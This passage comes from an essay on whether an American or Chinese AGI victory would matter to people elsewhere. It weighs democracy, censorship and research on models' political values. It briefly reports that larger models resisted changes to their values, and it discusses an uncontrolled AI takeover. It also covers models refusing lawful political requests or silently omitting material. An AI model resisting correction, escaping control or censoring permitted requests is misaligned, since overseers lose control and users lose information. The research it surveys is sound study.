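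Some replies did concern how outsiders would fare. One respondent pointed out that Americans created Wikipedia and give it away, while the Chinese government blocks it. Another, an American, thought Americans at least argue about whether to put America first, while people in China were usually confused by the idea that a country might have any other policy. This difference would help outsiders if it were real and affected what the two governments did. But the respondent was relying on a few conversations, and the current American president uses "America First" as a slogan.

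Singer suggests a slightly different test. Like Beitz, he imagines choosing rules for the world without knowing one's own nationality. Someone choosing this way would have about a 4% chance of being American, a 17% chance of being Chinese and a 79% chance of being neither, so the result will often be similar to that of Tomás B.'s test.

The two tests can still give different answers, because Tomás B.'s leaves out about a fifth of humanity. An American victory might affect Chinese people more than anyone else. They might get cheap medicine and more freedom, or live under the control of a hostile foreign power. A Brazilian who thought only about Brazil would miss these effects, which someone who might turn out to be Chinese would consider. The same problem arises for Americans if China wins.

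Outsiders also disagree with each other. A Taiwanese engineer and a Russian general, for example, would probably want different winners. Someone who takes the test seriously has to imagine being each of them, along with a Nigerian farmer and an Indian programmer, rather than rely on one foreigner who agrees with America or one who fears it.

### Future people, animals and digital minds

Pogge's definition covers every living human being. It leaves out people not yet born, animals, and any digital minds (AI systems or simulated people that have experiences), all of whom AGI could affect.

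Future people matter most to this question if AGI leads to lock-in, in which the same rulers or rules stay in place for a very long time. Most people living under them would have been born after the race was won. National loyalty offers little guidance about these people. An official might care more about the Americans of 2100 than about the Kenyans of 2100, but countries merge, split and disappear, and in a thousand years the same people may be descended from both. Anyone who gives future people equal weight will worry less about which country gets rich in the 2030s and more about whether later generations can undo that country's mistakes.

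If all people count equally because they can feel pleasure and pain, then animals count too. We can infer little about how a country would treat them from whether it is a democracy. Both America and China raise billions of animals a year, many of them in factory farms. AGI could make factory farming much worse by making meat cheaper to produce, or end it by developing good substitutes. Someone who cares about animals would want to know which of these each country is likely to choose, though perhaps neither government has given it much thought.

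Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. If they can, digital minds could eventually far outnumber people, because software is easy to copy. Kant's moral community includes all rational beings, so a Kantian might admit some AI systems even if they felt nothing. Digital minds would probably be citizens of neither America nor China, whichever country built them. Goodin's view that everyone shares responsibility for refugees, who have no government of their own to protect them, would then fit digital minds well. They would also be in more danger than most refugees, because they could be changed or switched off by the company that owned their computers.

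People who write about alignment sometimes use "cosmopolitan" in another sense, for someone who values minds unlike our own. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares (2023) says he would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways he could hardly understand. But he does not expect an AI takeover to produce one, because caring about the happiness of strange minds is itself a value, and an AI built without it might fill the universe with machinery that enjoys nothing. This kind of cosmopolitanism has little to do with nationality. Someone who would welcome friendly aliens might still support tariffs on Chinese cars, and a person who treats every nationality alike need not care about machines.

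## Is a national victory good or bad in itself?

The value-neutrality thesis is that a country's victory is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its value depends on what follows. Someone who counts every person equally might still disagree, and think that an American victory is good and a Chinese one bad whatever happens next. People already judge vaccines by their effects. It may matter that a vaccine is Swiss if Swiss regulators are strict, but a Swiss vaccine that does not work is as useless as any other ineffective vaccine.

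The argument for the thesis has three premises:

1. An impartial judge cares about a country's victory only because of its effects on people and on any other beings that matter.
2. Those effects depend on whether the AI is under human control, on what its controllers want and which rules they must obey, and on how they treat everyone else.
3. The nationality of the winner settles none of these things.

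So nationality alone gives an impartial judge no reason to prefer one winner over another. The judge may still badly want America to win because of what that would probably lead to.

An American who wants her country to win the way she wants its Olympic team to win can reject the first premise, since she is not trying to be impartial. The second premise may leave something out, such as how soon sick people would get new medicines, but adding it would not harm the argument, because nationality does not settle that either. The third premise is the easiest to misread. Nationality can make something more likely without settling it. For example, an American project is more likely than a Chinese one to face independent courts, but a president might ignore them.

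### Four cases

Suppose an AI company moves from San Francisco to Vancouver just before it builds AGI, taking its staff, chips and models with it. The victory is now Canadian, but if the Canadian government treats the company much as the American one did, a Brazilian has little reason to care. She might care a bit, because Canada has no nuclear weapons and could not easily use AGI to dominate anyone. A move to Shenzhen would matter far more, since the Chinese government could then give the company orders. Either move matters to her only to the extent that it changes which government can command the company and what that government would do with the power.

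In the second case, the company stays in San Francisco, but the president suspends elections and ignores the courts. Anyone who favored America because its voters can remove bad leaders should be much less keen on an American victory. They might hope that China stays close behind, so that neither government can dominate. A supporter could reply that elections would be more likely to return in America, which has held them for over two centuries, than to begin in China. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what would follow the victory, so it is consistent with the thesis.

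Suppose that a Chinese project gets AGI first under a treaty that other countries can enforce. Foreign inspectors watch its data centres, other governments can shut it down, and every country gets the medicines the AGI invents. The American project that came second answers only to the president. Most outsiders would have good reason to prefer the Chinese victory. A sceptic will say that China would break the treaty. One respondent to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* accuses China of breaking its treaty with Britain over Hong Kong, which Britain had no practical way to enforce. This objection is a strong reason to doubt that an enforceable AGI treaty will ever exist. But anyone who would prefer the American project even if the treaty worked has to explain how an American victory would be better for people in other countries, such as Brazil.

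Finally, a company in California builds a superintelligence that it cannot control, and the AI takes over. America has won only in that an American company built it first, and Americans lose as much as everyone else. The builder's country could still matter before the takeover, if developers there were more careful.

### Nationality as a guide

Real decisions are made with less information than this. Nobody knows who will be president when AGI arrives, or what the Chinese government will want by then. Nationality might therefore be useful as a predictor even if it doesn't matter in itself, just as car insurers use age because 19-year-olds have more accidents.

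The thesis allows for this. Let f stand for a full description of how a victory turns out: who controls the AI, what they want, what restrains them and how they treat others. The expected value of an American victory is then

V(America wins) = Σ P(f | America wins) × V(f)

The expected value of a national victory is found by multiplying the value of each way it could turn out by its probability and adding up the results. Which country wins affects the probabilities but not V(f), the value of each outcome once everything else about it is known.

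Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders would do well in 60% of American victories and 40% of Chinese ones. An outsider would then have a good reason to hope for an American victory. If the American government suspended elections, the outsider would need a new estimate for American victories without elections, which might be only 30%.

How much to rely on nationality therefore depends on what else people know. One LessWrong respondent expected a Chinese project to be more secretive than an American one, and mentioned China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replied that people didn't need to guess from the country, because the top companies publish little wherever they are. A third asked whether Chinese companies had published plans for handling dangerous models, and whether any of their employees had resigned over safety. These questions are more useful than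 general ones about national character because they concern the people building the AI.

Nationality is most informative about things nobody can observe yet. The third respondent also noted that Americans would have a couple of elections in which to change direction before anything became permanent, while Chinese people might have none. This is a real advantage if the elections take place.

Nationality is less useful for predicting what a country would do with a decisive strategic advantage. Both governments built their records while they had rivals and needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers to follow orders. A government with obedient AI and no rivals would need neither. It might still behave well, but its past conduct would be weak evidence either way.

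### The value of governing oneself

If a wise dictator used AGI to give people exactly the lives they would have voted for, many people would still think something was missing, because nobody had been able to choose. If they are right, self-government has value apart from its results. A victory by a democracy might then be good in a way that health and income do not measure.

This is a good reason to count being ruled without a say as an effect in its own right, even when the ruler is kind. But it gives little support to the idea that the winner's nationality matters in itself, since an America without elections would lack self-government and a democratic China would have it.

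Self-government also belongs to the people who govern themselves. As Miller's view of nationality implies, permanent American control would take self-government away from Kenyans, however fair American elections were, and so would Chinese control. But if America won, Americans would keep control of their own affairs.

An impartial judge should give some weight to Americans' interest in governing themselves, since it counts as much as anyone else's. But that interest does not give Kenyans much reason to want America to dominate. Kenyans would do better if no country dominated, because they and Americans could then both govern themselves.

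### How national values might get into AI

Another objection is that the winner's nationality does matter, because AI systems will have the values of the country that builds them. Politicians often assume this without saying how it would happen. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), an essay in AI Frontiers, describes three ways it could.

The first is dominance, in which a country with a large enough lead becomes so powerful that its culture and institutions spread too, as Britain's did after the industrial revolution. Drexel thinks this is the usual assumption in Washington, and that it leads officials to suppose American values will spread without deliberate effort if America stays ahead. He doubts that either country will get a large enough lead, since Chinese companies trail by only months.

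The second is that developers build values into the technology, on purpose or by accident. Drexel's main example is the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control. But China, with help from American companies, turned its part of the internet into a system of surveillance and censorship. He concludes that a technology does not automatically keep the values of the society that invented it. He also thinks American AI may already be weakening democracy through deepfakes and political manipulation.

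The third is negotiation, in which rivals may agree on rules for a dangerous technology because the rules suit both of them, as America and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The values in the rules would then depend on who wrote them, and the country with the best AI might not get everything it wanted.

Drexel wants America to pay more attention to the second and third, and proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. He assumes that American values would be good for other countries, but a Kenyan would want him to show it. Still, his essay supports the third premise of the neutrality argument, because on his account people put values into AI, and a country can win the race without putting its values in.

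Only the second route can be tested on today's AI models, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

### What models say about politics

The best-known study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. It then showed each description to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The study used this indirect method because models often change their answers to direct questions about politics when the wording changes slightly.

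American models responding in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models responding in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions. The two groups differed in both language and country of origin, but each factor also made a difference separately.

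Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable to people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favorable to people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's model was more favorable to America and Europe than Baidu's. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and all these models are at least two years old.

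Surveys of broader values show less of a national divide. Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about morals and beliefs, and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. Their paper, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), found that American values persist in the Chinese models.

*More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes a test in which The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Researchers use this survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. Most of the models favored self-expression. China's DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had nearly identical results, but R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular scale.

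The language of a question may affect a model's answer more than who built the model. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English and in two forms of written Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model.

Part of the reason seems to be that governments influence what people write in each language, and models learn from that writing. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026, shows that text from Chinese state media appears in training data. The researchers also asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88%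 of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. One of the researchers later repeated the tests on newer models and found the same pattern. The Chinese government has therefore had some influence on American AI without winning any race.

*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the later stage in which a company teaches a model how to behave. Both explanations could be partly right. If post-training matters more, a model's values depend heavily on the company's decisions, and a government that can give the company orders can change those values.

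### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the government before launching a service that could shape public opinion. They had done so for 611 services by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

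Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones less than 3%. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

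The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. If Chinese models were just worse, or reflected a different culture, they should have done about as badly on those questions as on the others. The Chinese model that refused least often also dated from before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that such comparisons cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. More direct evidence comes from the Chinese regulator, which has publicly described how companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during one of its enforcement campaigns.

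Those models date from 2023 to early 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a democracy or an invented place. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused these requests in English.

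| Models from | Requests about China | Requests about a democracy | Requests about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise the government's supporters, compared with 24% of requests to express support. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

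These results do not show that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics everywhere. Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests with equally harmful requests on other subjects. Chinese models seemed an extra 18 percentage points stricter about the political ones. But randomly shuffling the country labels produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

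Counting only refusals can also understate censorship. The Chinese models dodged 23% of the political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 seldom refused outright but often reworded or left out sensitive material. The title of *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that handle images. Users may never notice an omission, so they may not know to look elsewhere as they could after a refusal.

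American models follow some foreign restrictions too. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, nearly all of them American. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump but none of the five against the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group. Thailand's laws affected what some of these models would write for a user in Australia, even though Thailand built none of them.

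For an outsider, then, a model's country of origin matters most on subjects that the Chinese government cares about. A Kenyan student could probably use a Chinese model to study chemistry or criticise her own president, but she should not rely on it for the history of Tibet.

### How models weigh lives

An AI model may not share the national loyalties of the people who built it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, an American model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

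They reached these numbers by giving the model many pairs of outcomes and making it choose one from each pair. Some outcomes involved different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, they then fitted a curve to the choices:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here U is how much the model appears to value saving N people, and a and b are constants for that country. To find the exchange rate between two countries, they looked for the numbers of lives at which the two curves gave the same value. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

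N(US) / N(Japan) = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a)

The constant a measures how much the model responds to larger numbers of lives. When a is small, the formula turns even a slight preference between countries into a huge exchange rate. A ratio of ten to one could therefore mean that GPT-4o strongly preferred Japanese people, or that it had a mild preference and responded only weakly to the number of lives.

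Critics also pointed out that the prompt described each outcome as an observation about the world and asked which world the model would prefer. A model might take news about patients in some country as evidence about the country's hospitals, and choose on that basis. When one critic reworded the question to avoid this, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. It consistently treated the lives as equal when other researchers let it give a neutral answer. A later test of newer models, using a similar method, found that nearly all still weighed lives unequally by race or sex, with Grok 4 Fast the main exception. These results are a reason to keep testing, but they do not show whom a model would save in a real emergency.

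Mazeika and colleagues also found that as models became more capable, their preferences became more alike, even across model families. The researchers suspect this is because developers train the models on much of the same text. If the trend continues, an American AGI and a Chinese one might have more similar values than the two governments do.

The Center for AI Safety, where several of these researchers work, now asks models about countries more directly. In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro which of two countries they would rather see gain influence, and which they trusted more to be a force for good. The researchers report clear differences in which countries the models favor. Such preferences would matter if governments used AI systems for foreign policy advice, though the answers might again depend on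 how the questions are worded.

### What an owner can order

What a model says about human rights is weak evidence of what it would do for an owner who wanted to violate them, because the owner can give it new instructions or retrain it. In the Nature paper, researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. According to Osmonbekov, its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic. Llama 2 was an American model, but anyone with a copy could retrain it on propaganda.

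Retraining can also serve better purposes. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which reduced its political bias even on questions it had not seen in training. But a dictator could use the same method to give a model the preferences of a different assembly.

If winning means making the products that everyone uses, the content of the models' answers matters a lot. Hundreds of millions of people would get their news and history from the winner's AI, and subtle omissions could shape what they believed for decades. If winning means a decisive strategic advantage, who can give the AI orders matters more. An AI whose answers favor democracy could still help destroy a foreign army if its owner had trained it to obey.

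An owner's nationality would matter less if AI systems began to disobey their owners. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values, though only in their answers to hypothetical choices. A superintelligence that did resist such changes would be at least partly out of human control, so its own values would matter more than its owner's nationality.

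A developer could also try to build an AI that obeyed most orders but refused to help anyone seize power. That would protect outsiders better than an AI that merely praised democracy. But a later owner, or a government that took over the company, might retrain the AI to remove the refusal, and this could happen as easily in the United States as in China.

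## The argument that a democratic winner is better for everyone

If an AI obeys whoever owns it, a great deal depends on which government can give it orders, and on what would stop that government from giving terrible ones. The best impartial case for an American victory starts here. Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each made parts of it. It has four premises:

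1. AI could make a dictatorship permanent, because the dictator would no longer need people to carry out orders.
2. Elections, courts and a free press restrain governments and help them correct their mistakes.
3. Open societies are more likely to keep improving their moral views.
4. A dominant democracy would do less harm abroad than a dominant dictatorship.

Someone in Kenya who accepted all four would have reason to prefer a democratic winner to the CCP. Preferring an American winner in particular would take a further argument, since Canada and Japan are democracies too.

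### Dictators who need nobody

Dictators need thousands of people to obey them, and sometimes those people refuse. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and sent the troops in under other officers. In Romania that December, the army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days.

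AI could remove this limit. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes armed drones that could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems that could read all of a country's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government. He also worries about personal AI assistants that get to know people over years and slowly change their opinions. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detectors and robot police who never disobey. He notes that no dictatorship has lasted forever, and thinks superintelligence could end the coups and revolts that brought down past ones.

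Anthropic points to Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric records and phone monitoring to control people on a scale that human police could not manage alone.

The surveillance part of this argument is easy to believe, because AI already reads and sorts messages well. Robot police are further off. A dictator would also still have to trust the engineers who trained and maintained the AI, at least until AI systems did that work too, but depending on 50 engineers is much safer than depending on a million soldiers.

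A dictator who felt safe might also be kinder. Governments police speech largely because they fear it will lead to revolt. If everyone knew that revolt was impossible, the CCP might let people say what they liked and use small drones to stop the occasional violent rebel. A superintelligence could help it plan the economy without repeating Mao's disasters. Some people who want America to win accept this, and expect that life under a CCP with superintelligence would be fairly good for most people. They still object that well-established dictatorships have seldom relaxed their control, and that free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything. People would also know that the government could withdraw these freedoms at any time.

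One version of this concession is harder to accept. If trillions of people will live in the future, and the CCP has absorbed its minorities by then, its present treatment of Uyghurs will make up a tiny part of total suffering and happiness. This is right if only total welfare counts, but accepting it means treating the disappearance of a people as a reason to worry less about how they disappeared.

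A bigger problem for the argument is that an American victory might not prevent any of this. China is about six months behind, and a government does not need the world's best model to spy on its own citizens. Amodei himself warns that even if no power could conquer the others, the world might split into blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing its own people. So how much an American lead would help people in China depends on what America would do with it.

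Aschenbrenner and Amodei have different plans. Aschenbrenner would wait until America was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs. This might well prevent a war, but it would leave the CCP free to impose on 1.4 billion people the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears.

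Amodei wants to change the dictatorships themselves. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sets out an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off giving up the contest. Amodei would also use AI to get uncensored information into dictatorships. He imagines dissidents with an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

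Amodei's plan offers Chinese people more than Aschenbrenner's, but it is also more dangerous, because the CCP would correctly see it as a long-term attempt to overthrow the government. Amodei expects AI to favor better health, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor democracy by itself.

For people in other countries, the more immediate worry may be that their own government will buy China's tools. Anthropic says Chinese exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere silence dissent. An American lead would reduce this trade only if American products replaced Chinese ones and American companies refused to sell theirs for repression. American companies have not always refused, as the history of China's internet shows. Autocrats could also keep using any open models they had already downloaded.

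The first premise gives people everywhere a good reason to fear a dictator with AGI, but a much weaker reason to care whether America gets AGI six months before China.

### Correcting mistakes

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". A country that might be wrong needs ways to find out and change course. On a related point, Anthropic says on its policy page that governments which answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology.

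The Great Leap Forward shows what can happen without such checks. From 1958, Mao's government forced peasants into communes. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued for about two more years. Tens of millions of people died. A free press would probably have reported the famine early, and an elected government would have had to respond.

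China's defenders can point out that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty since the late 1970s, when the average person in China was poorer than the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. A software engineer in Shenzhen who grew up in a village without electricity could reasonably think that the Chinese government had done more for its people in her lifetime than the American government had for Americans. The CCP can also change policy quickly. In 2022, it dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks of large protests.

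Critics reply that much of the growth came from ending terrible policies, and that Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, first under dictators and later as democracies. This is fair, but ending bad policies does not guarantee growth. Russia abandoned communism too, and its economy collapsed, so the CCP must have done something right.

But China's major change of course came only after Mao died in 1976. A dictator with AGI might live much longer than Mao, thanks to new medicines, or leave instructions for an AI to enforce after his death. Some policies also lasted for decades after their purpose had gone. Chinese women were having about six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1977. Parents could not vote against the one-child policy, which the government introduced after most of this fall had happened and kept for 35 years.

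American democracy has also been slow to help people without votes. Slavery lasted for almost 90 years after independence, and most Black people in the South could not vote until 1965. This matters for outsiders, who have no vote in American elections either.

Democracies can fail, too. Suppose that after an American victory there was a chance p each year that the United States became a dictatorship, and that AI then made the dictatorship permanent. The chance that democracy would survive for n years is

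P(survival) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this chance falls to half after 69 years and to less than 1% after 459. For democracy to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, p would have to be about one in 10,000. No democracy has lasted long enough to show that it is anywhere near that safe. Unless people used AI to make democracy much more stable, an American victory might only postpone permanent dictatorship.

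Even so, postponing it would be valuable, because Americans would have decades to strengthen their institutions, whereas a CCP victory might begin with a permanent dictatorship. Amodei ranks democratic governments second, after the CCP, in his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. This comparison is less reassuring than it would have been 20 years ago, because American checks on power have weakened.

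The second premise holds up best against these objections. It requires only that Americans would have a better chance than Chinese people of removing a government that was neither wise nor kind, and that some of them would use that chance.

### Whether morals would keep improving

Even a rich and peaceful future could be much worse than it needed to be. If someone in 1800 had fixed the world's values forever, women might never have got the vote, and slavery might still be legal. People alive today are probably making moral mistakes as serious as these without noticing.

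Some people who expect life under the CCP to be comfortable still hope that America wins, because they think the best possible future may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and that new ideas do better where people can argue freely. Much of the recent growth in concern for women, minorities and animals came from people who were free to criticise their own societies. If humanity spreads through space, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous. The argument does not depend on Chinese culture being worse. Taiwan shares much of that culture, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

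But freedom of thought helps bad ideas as well as good ones, so an open society gives people more ideas to choose from without ensuring that they choose well. Karl Marx wrote *Capital* in London, where the government left him alone. Many people in the West also believe that some people deserve to suffer forever.

The evidence is also a problem, because anyone who measures moral progress by how close other societies have come to modern Western views will find that the West is ahead. A devout Muslim in Jakarta might agree that ending slavery was progress but think that much of what followed was decline. Abolition is strong evidence that free argument can improve morals, because almost everybody now accepts the result. But many later examples will convince only people who already believe those changes were progress.

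AGI might also make open societies less varied. Americans disagree partly because millions of them run companies, edit newspapers and teach classes in their own way. If copies of a few AI systems did most of this work, there might be less real disagreement, even if the law still protected it.

Aschenbrenner puts his faith in experiment, competition and the correction of errors, and he warns that anyone with superintelligence would face a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and impose a grand plan. If he is right, Americans would be tempted too. A decisive American victory would also end much of the competition between countries. Someone unsure which values are right might prefer several free countries to have powerful AI, so that each could learn from the others' mistakes.

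The third premise is plausible, but it supports keeping the future open more than it supports any particular winner. An American government that used AGI to lock in its own values would lose this advantage over the CCP.

### How democracies behave abroad

Nathan Robinson thinks Amodei is asking the wrong question. In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, he argues that foreigners should ask whether a government is aggressive, because authoritarianism describes how it treats its own people. By that test he considers America far more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the capture of Venezuela's president and Trump's threats to take Greenland by force. Amodei himself writes that the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI are Chinese.

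For more than 60 years, political scientists have studied how democracies behave abroad. Their clearest finding is that democracies almost never fight each other. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, traces this research to Dean Babst. In 1964, he went through a list of 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

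Something else, such as trade or alliances, might explain the pattern. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that, to explain it away, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. Hegre (2014), in *Democracy and Armed Conflict*, also concludes that the pattern largely holds up, though he takes seriously the possibility that wealth and social conditions produce both democracy and peace.

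This finding is about pairs of countries and does not show that democracies are peaceful in general. According to the encyclopedia entry *Peace and Democracy*, most analyses have found that democracies take part in wars just as much as other countries do. In *The Hazard of War*, Raknerud and Hegre (1997) attribute this to democracies' tendency to join each other's wars, which is much stronger than their tendency to avoid fighting each other. Amodei's coalition might strengthen the tendency to join wars, since its members would promise to defend one another.

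Some evidence points the other way. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace* (Huth, Gelpi and colleagues, 1996) took into account how satisfied each country was with the existing international order. Once a crisis had begun, democracies held back from violence mainly against other democracies. But they seemed less likely to get into crises at all, whether or not the other country was a democracy.

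Democracies do not seem to fight more humanely than other countries, so their record in war gives foreigners little reason to expect mercy from them. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were more likely than other countries to kill over 50,000 civilians. They killed more when a war became a long struggle to wear down the enemy, and they did not appear to kill fewer in recent wars. Downes sees some support for the idea that accountability to voters is part of the cause. Voters usually care more about their own soldiers than about the enemy's civilians, so a leader who wants to be re-elected may bomb a city to end a war sooner. Other researchers have found no clear difference between types of government.

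The record also includes actions short of war. Lindsey O'Rourke's book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 secret American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, about ten times the number of open attempts. The United States helped remove elected leaders in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, it supported the army and its allies as they killed at least 500,000 people whom they accused of being communists.

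These operations make the peace between democracies less reassuring to outsiders. According to a review in The Austrian, a libertarian magazine, O'Rourke reasons that if shared liberal values kept democracies from harming each other, America would have supported other democracies, but it sometimes overthrew them. One reply, from the political scientist John Owen, whom Democracy Action Lab cites, is that liberal democracies trust only the countries they see as liberal democracies. If he is right, a Guatemalan's safety depended on how officials in Washington saw Guatemala.

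H-Diplo's *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), a scholarly discussion of O'Rourke's book, notes the appeal of manipulating another country's politics without having to take responsibility. Secrecy was part of that appeal because voters cannot punish a president for something they don't know about.

AGI could weaken the existing restraints on democracies going to war. James Fearon argued in 1994 that voters punish democratic leaders for backing down, which makes their threats more believable and leads other countries to settle. Other scholars stress that public debate slows leaders down and that opposition parties attack them for starting unjustified wars. These restraints work best when the public can see a war and suffers losses from it. A president who could send drones instead of soldiers, or have AI systems secretly disrupt another country's elections, would have less to fear from voters.

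### The two countries' records

Robinson writes that China has nothing comparable to America's record of aggression. That is about right for this century, but he leaves out some earlier history. China supported the Khmer Rouge, who killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979, soon after Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power. China's restraint may also partly reflect its limited means. For most of the period since 1945, it was poor and had a weak navy, while the United States was the strongest country in the world and had troops on several continents.

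| | United States | China under the CCP |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest harms at home | Slavery; the destruction of Native American societies | The Great Leap famine; mass detention of Uyghurs |
| Harms abroad during the Cold War | The Vietnam War; 64 covert attempts to change governments; support for the Indonesian killings | Support for the Khmer Rouge; the invasion of Vietnam |
| Harms abroad since 2000 | The invasion of Iraq; the attack on Venezuela | Exports of surveillance tools; threats against Taiwan; pressure on critics abroad |
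| How it has changed course | Elections, lawsuits and public protest, often after long delays | Large reforms after Mao died; little open discussion of past crimes |

How much Robinson's distinction matters depends on what the winner gains. If the winner gets a lead of a few months, other countries will still run their own affairs. A Brazilian will then care mostly about wars, coups and threats, and she can infer little about how China will treat Brazil from how it treats Uyghurs. America looks worse on wars, coups and threats, at least for people whose governments it dislikes, though people in Taiwan worry more about China.

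If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, everyone would be within its power, as only its own subjects are now. The distinction between subjects and foreigners would then no longer matter, and the most relevant evidence would be how each government has treated people who could not resist it.

That evidence counts heavily against the CCP. Aschenbrenner notes that it recently put a million Uyghurs in camps and that it calls parents in to police stations when their children attend protests overseas. Hong Kong may be the closest thing to a test of what happens when people used to other freedoms come under its control. China promised that the city could keep its own system until 2047, but since 2020 the authorities there have jailed opposition politicians and forced the largest pro-democracy newspaper to close. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that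 it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, but those countries would have to rely on its goodwill.

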